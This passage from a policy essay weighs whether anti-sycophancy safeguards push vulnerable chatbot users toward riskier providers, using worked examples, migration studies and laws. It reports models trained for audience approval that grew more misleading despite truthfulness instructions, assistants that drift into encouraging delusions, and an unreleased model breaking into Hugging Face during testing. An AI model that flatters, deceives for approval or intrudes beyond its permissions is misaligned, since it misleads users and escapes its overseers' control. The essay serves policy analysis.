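Suppose instead that a product has 1,000 users and all the harm falls on 50 of them. Each of the 50 suffers 10 units of harm before the safeguard, 4 after it, and 30 after switching to the alternative. As before, the safeguard removes 60% of the harm, and the alternative is three times as harmful as the original product.

Before the change, total harm is 50 × 10 = 500. If nobody leaves, the safeguard reduces it to 200. But if 15 of the vulnerable users move to the alternative, the total becomes 35 × 4 + 15 × 30 = 590. This is 18% more than before the change, although only 1.5% of all users left.

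A company that looked only at averages could sincerely report that it had cut harm by more than half when it had actually increased it. If the 15 people who left had been a random sample of all users, on average fewer than one of them would have been vulnerable, and total harm would have fallen to about 220. The threshold among vulnerable users is still 23%, but that is only 12 people, or 1.2% of all users.

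Vulnerable users may well be the most likely to leave, because people who relied on flattery or intimacy lose the most when a safeguard limits it. But strong attachment can also make people stay, as it did with some of the GPT-4o protesters.

A product can lose many more users and still have a much better result if most of the vulnerable users stay. Suppose 100 people who were never at risk leave, along with only 5 of the 50 vulnerable users. The company has lost 10.5% of its users, seven times as many as before, but harm falls from 500 to 45 × 4 + 5 × 30 = 330. The share of users who leave is therefore a poor guide to whether a safeguard worked unless the provider also knows who left.

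OpenAI has estimated how many of its users show signs of emotional attachment, psychosis or mania, so it could check whether those users became less active after a change. It would still have to find out where they went, perhaps by surveying people who had agreed to be contacted.

Vulnerable users who multi-home, and take only their late-night conversations to a more permissive chatbot, should count among the 15 too.

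### People who quit and people who join later

Some people who leave stop using AI altogether. Suppose that only 10 of the 15 vulnerable users move to the alternative and the other 5 quit. If those 5 then suffer no harm, total harm is 35 × 4 + 10 × 30 = 440, which is 12% lower than before the safeguard, even though the same number of people have left.

However, a person who gives up a chatbot may also lose something that helped, as one minor reported after being shut out by an age limit. If losing the chatbot did each of the 5 quitters 12 units of harm, slightly more than the old chatbot had done, total harm would return to 500, the same as without the safeguard.

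A calculation limited to existing users also leaves out people who choose an assistant later. In the example with values of 1, 0.4 and 3, if 250 of 1,000 users move, which is above the threshold, harm rises from 1,000 to 1,050. Over the next year, another 500 people look for an assistant. Under the old version, they would have suffered 500 units of harm. Under the new one, if 25 of them go straight to the alternative and the rest join, they suffer 475 × 0.4 + 25 × 3 = 265. Total harm across both groups is then 1,315 with the safeguard and 1,500 without it.

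A safeguard can seem to fail in its first months, when existing users leave because they miss the earlier version, and still prevent harm in the long run, because new users never knew that version. But the people harmed in those first months don't benefit when others are better protected a year later.

### What happened after Reddit's bans

Researchers haven't followed AI users from one product to another, but *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) studied two online communities that moved to new websites after Reddit sanctioned them. In February 2020, Reddit stopped most users from posting in r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump. In November 2017, it had banned r/Incels, a forum for men who blamed their looks for their lack of a partner. Leaders of both groups set up their own websites and encouraged members to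 follow.

The researchers compared more than 6 million posts from the 120 days before and after each move. Daily posts fell from their pre-move average by 55% in the Trump community and 73% in the incel community. The Trump community also had 65% fewer daily active users and 30% fewer newcomers. The incel community had been growing quickly until the ban, and its number of newcomers fell even more sharply.

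Those who remained seemed more active, since the number of posts per user rose by 31% in the Trump community and more than doubled in the incel one. This could have meant that the bans had stirred people up. To check, the researchers looked for identical usernames on Reddit and the new sites, and found 8,651 people from r/The_Donald and 286 from r/Incels. These people had been unusually active before the move, and most of them became less active after it. By my reckoning the averages imply—

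though only roughly—that a typical matched user posted about 43% less after leaving r/The_Donald and 31% less after leaving r/Incels.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used software to score how rude or disrespectful each post was. The share of posts that counted as toxic rose by about 32% among the matched Trump supporters. It rose by about 10% among the matched incels, but that increase could have been chance in such a small group.

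A rough calculation suggests that the total amount of toxic content still fell. Across the whole Trump community, posts about its favourite targets, such as Democrats and leftists, became about 42% more likely to be toxic right after the move. If the same increase had applied to all its posts, a 55% drop in posting would have left about 64 toxic posts for every 100 before the move. But harm may not be proportional to the number of toxic posts. A few members who become more extreme could do more damage than many who are merely rude, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say they can't tell whether the drop in activity outweighs the rise in toxicity.

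They also followed each group to only one new site. After Reddit banned r/Incels, another Reddit forum, r/Braincels, reportedly became popular, so some of the activity that seemed to disappear had probably moved there.

Chatbot users might move more easily than these communities did. A forum is worth little unless its other members move too, whereas a companion app works for one person alone, so activity should fall less when someone switches chatbots. But the Trump community may have become more hostile partly because the new group was made up of its most committed members, and a person who switches chatbots alone doesn't join such a group.

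The study also gives a reason to act early. Banning a community slows its growth, so an earlier ban leaves fewer people to move. Similarly, a provider that limits romantic conversation when a product is new will have fewer attached users to lose than one that waits for years, as Replika did.

### Friction, responsibility and design

One reply to the objection is that leaving takes effort, and many people won't bother. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues attribute the fall in activity partly to the loss of Reddit's audience, who could easily come across these communities on the site. In the example with 50 vulnerable users, suppose the effort of finding an alternative keeps 5 of the 15 who would have moved with the safer assistant. Total harm is then 40 × 4 + 10 × 30 = 460 instead of 590, and the safeguard succeeds.

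But the effort of switching mostly deters people who care little about what they have lost, and they may never have been at much risk. If it deters only them, the same 15 vulnerable users still leave and harm still rises to 590. Switching is also getting easier, now that people can talk to an uncensored model through a messaging app.

Another reply is that a provider is responsible for its own conduct, whatever its competitors do. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a similar problem in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, can take a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more enthusiastically. Someone who cares only about the outcome would tell George to accept. Williams thought this reasoning left out the special responsibility people have for what they do themselves.

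On this view, a company shouldn't flatter a user into a ruinous investment just because another company would do it more effectively. The reply is stronger when the company is unsure what would happen to users who left. It can study the harm in its own product's conversations, but it has to guess what those users would experience elsewhere. It also earns money from the users it keeps, so it has a motive to guess that the alternative is terrible.

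However, a company that has encouraged people to rely on an AI companion for years and then withdraws it overnight can foresee that some of them will rush to find a replacement. It therefore bears some responsibility for how they fare after they leave. This is an argument for giving notice and helping people through the change, as Character.AI tried to do for some of its heaviest young users, but a weak argument for leaving a dangerous product unchanged.

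The most practical reply is that better design can reduce departures. A provider can explain its refusals, make answers more specific or restrict only the riskiest conversations. The experiments on refusals and on users' ratings suggest that these changes would make an assistant more popular, although none measured whether people stayed.

A milder safeguard sometimes prevents more harm than a strict one. Take the original values of 1 for harm before the change and 3 at the alternative. Suppose a strict safeguard reduces harm to 0.4 for users who stay but drives away 15%. Average harm is then 0.85 × 0.4 + 0.15 × 3 = 0.79. If a milder version reduces harm only to 0.6 but drives away just 5%, the average is lower, at 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.72. If better explanations reduced departures from the strict version to 10%, its average would fall to 0.66, the lowest of the three.

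A provider can also go too far in trying to keep users. If it restores the agreeableness that made the old model dangerous, fewer people will leave, but the harm to everyone who stays will rise again. It is still unclear whether this happened with the warmer models that followed GPT-4o.

### How competition changes the models

The arithmetic so far treats the harm at each service as fixed, but providers can change their models to win back users or attract more. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when developers train models to compete for an audience's approval.

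The researchers used two small open-weight models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. A model wrote two versions of each item, and GPT-4o mini, playing 20 different people, chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the version that most of the simulated audience preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's reasons.

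Training usually made the models more popular. With the second method, the Qwen model's social media posts beat those of the untrained version 57.5% of the time, but the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The Llama model's sales pitches won about 56% of the time, while the share that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. The models did this despite instructions to be truthful.

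El and Zou measured five kinds of harmful behaviour in each of the two models, and it increased in nine of the ten cases. The exception was disinformation in the Llama model's social media posts, which fell from 7.8% to 5.5% with the second method even though the posts became more popular. Competing for approval therefore doesn't always make a model less honest. Nor does becoming less honest always make a model much more successful, since the Qwen model's sales pitches became more misleading but won barely more often.

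Most of the increases were small in absolute terms, and the audience was a language model, whose choices may differ from those of real customers. The researchers checked one result with people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. But no one in the experiment could return a product that didn't match its description or stop trusting a source that had misled them. Users of assistants can do both, although they may take months to find out that the advice was bad.

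The experiment shows how fear of departures could do damage even if few users leave, though it didn't measure whether they do. A provider that trains on approval to keep its users may increase the harm to everyone who stays. OpenAI's flattering HH update is a real example.

A safeguard could also make a rival's model more agreeable, including for the rival's existing users. If the people who switch to the rival mostly want more agreement, their ratings will train its model to agree more. Nobody has shown that this happens, and the flat trend that Conlon and Schwardmann found across commercial models suggests that any such effect has been weak so far, at least in conversations about economic decisions.

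### What AI companies say about less careful competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic have written policies on what they will do if competitors lack comparable safeguards. These policies cover extreme dangers, such as help with building biological weapons, but not how flattering or intimate a chatbot may be.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a competitor clause to its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected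 to the clause.

The clause may not last. Constantin reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, after one of its unreleased models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the framework to a new model and linked to the April 2025 announcement.

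According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped this pledge in February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The policy makes three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research.

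| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All competitors with such models can make a strong case that theirs are safe | Match or exceed their protections, and delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

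None of these commitments covers a close competitor with weak safeguards, which is the situation the displacement objection describes. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in that case, though it says it would strongly consider a pause. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. If the company relies heavily on competitors' risks to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. The company must also explain how its safeguards compare with theirs.

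Both companies exclude most everyday harms from these policies. Anthropic defines catastrophic risks as the most severe ones, such as threats to human existence, and deals with other concerns elsewhere. OpenAI says that even the risks of persuasive AI don't meet its definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi found this unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. So neither policy gives a company permission to make its chatbot more flattering because a rival has.

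The reasoning behind them doesn't transfer well to flattery anyway. Imagine five assistants with 200 users each, four of them careful and one careless. A determined attacker who wants help with a weapon can try all five and needs only one to comply, so the four careful companies may do little to stop him. But safeguards against flattery benefit the 800 people who use the careful assistants for as long as they stay, whatever happens to the other 200. The careless company can cancel that benefit only by attracting enough of the people at risk.

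## Rules that bind many providers

If a law made the careless company adopt the same safeguard as the other four, users could no longer avoid the safeguard by switching to that company. The careful companies could also stop worrying that their caution was sending customers to a rival. In practice, though, every rule applies to only some providers.

Suppose one company's safeguard drives away 100 people. Sixty go to large rivals, where each suffers 1 unit of harm, and 40 go to small sites, where each suffers 3, for a total of 180 units. A new rule then forces the large rivals to adopt the safeguard, cutting harm there to 0.4 units per person. Total harm falls to 144 if all 60 stay with the large rivals, but rises to 196 if 20 of them move to small sites.

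A rule with gaps can therefore make things worse for people who have already left one provider. But it also protects people who were using the large rivals all along, and they may get most of the benefit of a common rule. If there are 1,000 of them and the rule drives 50 to small sites, total harm to the group still falls from 1,000 units to 530.

### Companion laws in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) has applied since January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators who offer one to people in California must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the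 operator must disclose that it is artificial. For users they know to be minors, operators must also give a reminder every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual images and suggestions.

An injured user can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. But the law doesn't limit praise or agreement, so an assistant could legally call the restaurant plan brilliant every evening.

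It's also unclear whether the law covers general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, and people use ChatGPT for much more than that. Even so, in *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, the Future of Privacy Forum expects uncertainty about these products to continue.

New York's law, in force since November 2025, defines AI companions more narrowly. Under the text in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), a system is an AI companion only if it remembers earlier conversations, asks emotional questions without prompting and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. An assistant that waits for a user to mention her marriage and then endorses everything she says about it may therefore fall outside the law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and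 Consumer Protection reports that a California trade association prefers New York's definition because it considers California's too broad.

Operators of AI companions that meet New York's definition must have a protocol for detecting suicidal statements and referring users to help. They must also tell users of any age, at the start of a conversation and every three hours, that they are not communicating with a human. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, or about $450,000 a month. Penalties that large could close a small site, but a company the size of OpenAI could easily afford them.

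California's next law does address flattery, but only for children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. Naming it after a ChatGPT user suggests that lawmakers were not thinking only of companion apps.

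The California Senate's *A Victory for Children* lists outputs that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent, including romantic role-play and "excessive praise or flattery". Families can sue over violations, and operators must undergo independent audits. From July 2027, operators must assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially modified chatbot, according to CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026).

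Deciding when flattery becomes excessive is difficult. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, sets out the June draft's definitions. A reply was sycophantic if it validated the user's preferences or desires and its main purpose or effect was to optimise engagement. It was excessively sycophantic if it was also likely to substantially impair the user's autonomy or decisions.

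A prosecutor using that definition would have needed evidence about engagement. OpenAI had such evidence for its flattering HH update, because users in its own test were more likely to return. The more sycophantic chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment would have been harder to prosecute, because it made people more certain of their decisions but no more eager to use it again. A definition based on engagement could therefore miss flattery that misleads people without attracting them.

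### Applying existing law to flattery

State attorneys general argue that older laws already cover some chatbot behaviour. In August 2025, 44 of them wrote to AI companies about harm to children, including sexualised conversations. In December, 42 wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). In that letter, they treated sycophancy as a problem in itself.

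According to Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025), the attorneys general described outputs as sycophantic when a model single-mindedly pursues human approval. They consider such outputs "dark patterns", designs that manipulate users or impair their choices. Their states already require companies to warn users of risks and not to market defective products, so a company with a sycophantic chatbot might be liable without any new law.

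The letter also went to Replika's maker, Luka, and the companion apps Nomi and Chai. Its approach is broader than SB 1119 because it can protect adults and doesn't depend on whether a product counts as a companion. But the letter isn't binding, and a court might decide that ordinary praise is not a defect. In June 2026 a coalition of states subpoenaed OpenAI, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026). A subpoena can uncover internal documents, such as tests of how flattery affects use, that outsiders wouldn't otherwise see.

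The Federal Trade Commission can also demand information from companies to study an industry, without accusing anyone of breaking the law. In September 2025 it used this power to order Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how their chatbots affect children and how the companies test for harm and make money from engagement. The answers could help show whether companies profit from affirmation, but the orders don't require anyone to change a product, and none went to the small companion sites.

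### A federal rule or fifty state ones

Under a state law, a provider can still offer a different product in other states. A federal law would prevent that, and several proposals have advanced in Congress.

The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act on 30 April 2026. The bill would ban AI companions for minors and make chatbots disclose that they are not human (Office of Senator Hawley, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). It would also create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves, and it would require age verification (U.S. Senate, *GUARD Act*, 2026).

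Banning AI companions for minors would impose a restriction similar to Character.AI's on its competitors, so a teenager could not get around it by choosing another law-abiding app. Minors would no longer get affirmation from companions, but adults could still get as much flattery as before.

In August another Senate committee advanced four proposals on addictive design and chatbots. The House had already passed a rival package, which several senators called "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Congress was still debating AI regulation in mid-September, when McDaniel (2026) reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that a law might not come quickly.

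Congress could also weaken state safeguards through pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. A bipartisan House draft proposed three years of pre-emption (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The White House offered to accept federal online safety laws and age verification in return for limits on state AI laws (Stan, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators combined pre-emption with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

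Whether pre-emption would increase displacement depends on what replaces the state laws. A federal ban on excessive flattery would protect children in Nevada as well as California. A federal law that required only disclosure and overrode SB 1119 could leave Californian children less protected, even though it covered the whole country. In his December 2025 order on state AI laws, President Trump said his administration's pre-emption proposal should leave child-safety laws alone. That exception would help SB 1119 survive, but it would be less help to a future state law about flattery of adults.

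### Britain and China

Britain's Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with one another, search engines, and sites that publish pornography. It can apply to a companion site where people publish characters for others to use, but may not apply to a chatbot that talks to one person at a time and doesn't search the web. The Act's separate duties for pornography publishers don't cover purely written material, so erotic role-play in text can fall outside them too.

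In February 2026 the government promised to make all chatbot providers follow the Act's rules on illegal content. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism still found gaps in June. Even complete coverage would do little about affirmation, because it's legal to tell someone that a bad business plan is brilliant. But the Act does let the regulator, Ofcom, fine a foreign company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and ask a court to restrict access to its service.

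China has come closer to regulating dependence on chatbots for users of all ages. Its internet regulator published draft measures on human-like AI services in December 2025, and the final version took effect in July 2026. The draft barred providers from designing services to replace users' social contacts, control their psychology or make them dependent. It also required reminders after two hours of continuous use and required a person to step in when a user spoke of suicide.

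Under the draft, services with 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users needed a security assessment, which app stores had to check. This made it harder to reach a large audience without oversight, but left small services more room to operate without it. The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they don't protect an American who downloads a Chinese model.

| Instrument | Status in late 2026 | Limits on affirmation |
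|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force | None |
| New York's companion law | In force | None |
| California SB 1119 | Signed, with main duties from July 2027 | Excessive flattery of minors |
| US attorneys general letters | Warnings based on existing law | Sycophancy towards users of any age |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Orders for information | None, but it asks about engagement |
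| GUARD Act | Approved by a Senate committee in April | Would remove companions for minors |
| UK Online Safety Act | In force | None |
| China's measures on human-like AI | In force | Design that aims to create dependence |

### Small sites and downloaded models

California's laws apply to anyone who offers a companion chatbot to people in the state, even a developer in Paris whose site has 400 users. In practice, a family would have to find that developer, sue and collect the money. The California Legislature's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* gives an estimate of more than 100 companion apps in use worldwide but no reliable number for California, because new apps keep appearing.

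Authorities can often achieve more by going through the businesses those sites depend on. An app store can remove an app, a payment company can stop processing subscriptions and a hosting company can take a site offline. These steps make the alternative harder to find or use, even if the developer ignores California's authorities. But a teenager who finds only three working sites instead of 30 may still use one of them.

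Rules on providers don't affect copies of a model that people have already downloaded. A law could still regulate companies that offer uncensored models as a ready-made service, which would mostly affect people who would not install one themselves.

### What age checks for pornography did

Age-verification laws for pornographic sites provide the best measurements of how many users switch providers when only some providers follow a law. Since 2023, many American states have required these sites to verify that visitors are adults. Pornhub complied in some places but blocked visitors in most of these states, while some of its competitors continued without age checks.

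*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) measured how state age-verification laws affected Google searches. For each state with a law, the study compared searches after the law took effect with those in a weighted mix of states that had no such law and whose earlier search patterns were similar. It repeated the analysis with many different technical choices to check that the result didn't depend on any one of them.

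Searches for Pornhub fell by 51%, while searches for XVideos, a large site that did not comply, rose by 48.1%. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be somewhere else, rose by 23.6%. This is strong evidence of displacement, because searches in the comparison states show what would probably have happened anyway.

The 51% fall in searches for Pornhub and the 48.1% rise for XVideos don't mean that nearly everyone who left Pornhub went to XVideos, because the sites may have started with different numbers of searches. If Pornhub had 100 searches before the law and XVideos had 50, Pornhub would have lost 51 and XVideos would have gained about 24, fewer than half as many. If each had started with 100, XVideos would have gained almost as many as Pornhub lost. Other sites may also have gained some, and people who gave up wouldn't appear in any site's increase.

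VPN searches are harder to interpret. Someone who installs a VPN can visit Pornhub hundreds of times without searching for a VPN again, and other people search for one for work or to watch foreign television. The data also don't distinguish adults who disliked showing identification from children trying to get around the check, so they can't show how well the laws protected children.

Britain's experience suggests that part of the reaction fades. According to Ofcom's *Online Nation* report for 2025, daily users of VPN apps rose from about 650,000 before age checks became compulsory in July to more than 1.4 million in mid-August, then fell to about 900,000 by November. A month-long study of chatbot users could therefore overestimate how many people keep using workarounds. But a fall in VPN use alone wouldn't prove that people had accepted the rule, because some may have lost interest and others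 may have found sites that didn't require a VPN.

Erotic role-play is probably the closest chatbot equivalent to pornography. A rule against excessive praise would take away much less. The restaurant user might not notice it, and she would have no list of noncompliant assistants to search for. But a user attached to Replika might go to more trouble than someone who can watch a similar video on another site. The percentages from pornography shouldn't be used to predict what share of chatbot users would leave.

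### What companies can do without a law

Companies can compare their assistants without a law requiring it. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's models and published the results. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

Anthropic found some sycophancy in every model from both companies except o3. In simulated conversations, models sometimes questioned a user's apparently delusional beliefs at first but encouraged them after a few more exchanges, which a test limited to first replies would have missed. Anthropic saw this most often in its own Claude Opus 4 and in GPT-4.1.

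The exercise made it harder for either company to present sycophancy as only its rival's problem. But it set no passing score and didn't require anyone to withdraw a model. OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 before the results came out. The exercise covered two of the more careful providers but no companion apps, where displaced users might cause most concern.

A shared standard would need to specify which measure of sycophancy to use. For example, companies could publish their assistants' scores on the Reddit disputes that Cheng and colleagues used, so that customers could compare products. But a provider could train its model to do well on that kind of dispute while it continued to praise reckless investments, so the standard would need new questions and longer conversations.

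Outsiders can also check models against the specifications that companies publish for how they should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude both include guidance against sycophancy. Each company writes its own document and can revise it. But the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims, so a company that advertised an honest assistant while designing it to flatter users might face legal trouble, even though its promise was voluntary.

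App stores have more power over small developers. Apple bans overtly sexual material from its store, and Google requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive output. A companion app removed from both stores loses an easy way to attract customers. But neither store's rules limit how much an assistant may agree with a user, and a website doesn't need Apple's or Google's approval.

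### Objections and replies

Critics can reasonably object that no one can define sycophancy precisely enough for a law. Encouragement that helps one teenager finish her homework might persuade another to spend his savings. A provider facing lawsuits could make its chatbot cold to everyone, which would probably send more users elsewhere. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by regulating narrower behaviour, such as a companion chatbot using guilt to stop someone leaving a conversation, which is much easier to identify than overly warm praise for an essay. Narrower rules would still leave some harmful flattery unregulated.

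Adults may want a flattering assistant, and many people think they should be free to choose one. This objection to a rule against flattery is strongest when someone knowingly asks for encouragement, and weaker when they ask whether their restaurant can survive and get praise instead of an answer. A rule could make candour the default and let adults change it, so those who wanted flattery could get it without moving to another provider. That would protect people who never change the settings, but not a vulnerable adult who turns flattery on.

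Civil liberties groups have objected to wide-ranging bans for minors. They consider the GUARD Act's language too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) argues that some companions could help children as tutors or coaches, and that the bill would cut parents out of the decision. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, objects that another federal bill would impose one way of raising children. SB 1119 partly answers these objections by letting children keep using chatbots under default limits that a parent can change. It can't help a child whose parents never look at the settings, or one who has good reason to hide a conversation from them.

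Age checks reduce privacy for adults as well as children, because a provider can't identify the children without checking everyone. In 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at an outside supplier might have exposed images of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Someone who talks to a chatbot about her marriage has particular reason to fear a record linking the conversation to her passport.

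SB 1119 relies on a less intrusive check than asking for a document. A phone's operating system or app store sends the app an age bracket, such as 13 to 15. The bracket depends on the age entered when someone set up the device, so it protects privacy better than it prevents lying. The signal is designed for apps that people download and launch, so it may be less useful for companion sites opened in a browser. A stricter check would catch more children but give adults more reason to leave for a site without one.

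Large companies can also benefit from a rule that small ones can't afford. Suppose an annual audit costs $50,000. A company with a million users pays 5 cents per user, while a site with 400 users pays $125 per user. The American Innovators Network made a similar complaint about SB 1119's costs for start-ups. Big companies may also shape the exceptions. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are trying to exempt some of their key products.

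Lawmakers could require audits only from large providers, much as China's draft did with security assessments, but the exempt sites would include some that displaced users might choose. A better compromise would be to apply cheap duties to every provider, such as referring suicidal users to a crisis line and blocking sexual role-play with minors, and require audits only for products with large audiences. Some small sites would still close, but the closure of a site that can't afford to protect children from sexual conversations is a weak argument against the rule.

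Rules that differ between states add to the cost of compliance. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warns that a patchwork of laws would be hard to follow. A single federal standard would address that concern, but companies that wanted to weaken it would have only one legislature to persuade.

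Agreements between companies could avoid some of these problems, but antitrust law restricts deals between competitors. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding. The association argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work, but the Court held that it couldn't justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful. AI companies might make much the same argument if they agreed to make their assistants less flattering so that none would lose customers.

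Competing AI companies have more freedom to publish shared tests, as long as each company still decides for itself how to respond to the results. They can also lobby together for a law, which American antitrust law generally permits even if the law would reduce competition. OpenAI has already sought a law with a partner that is not a competitor, the nonprofit Common Sense Media. Early in 2026 the two proposed a California ballot measure on chatbots, then halted it after child-safety and civil society groups objected to its content and the process. Legislators used the measure's framework as a starting point for SB 1119.
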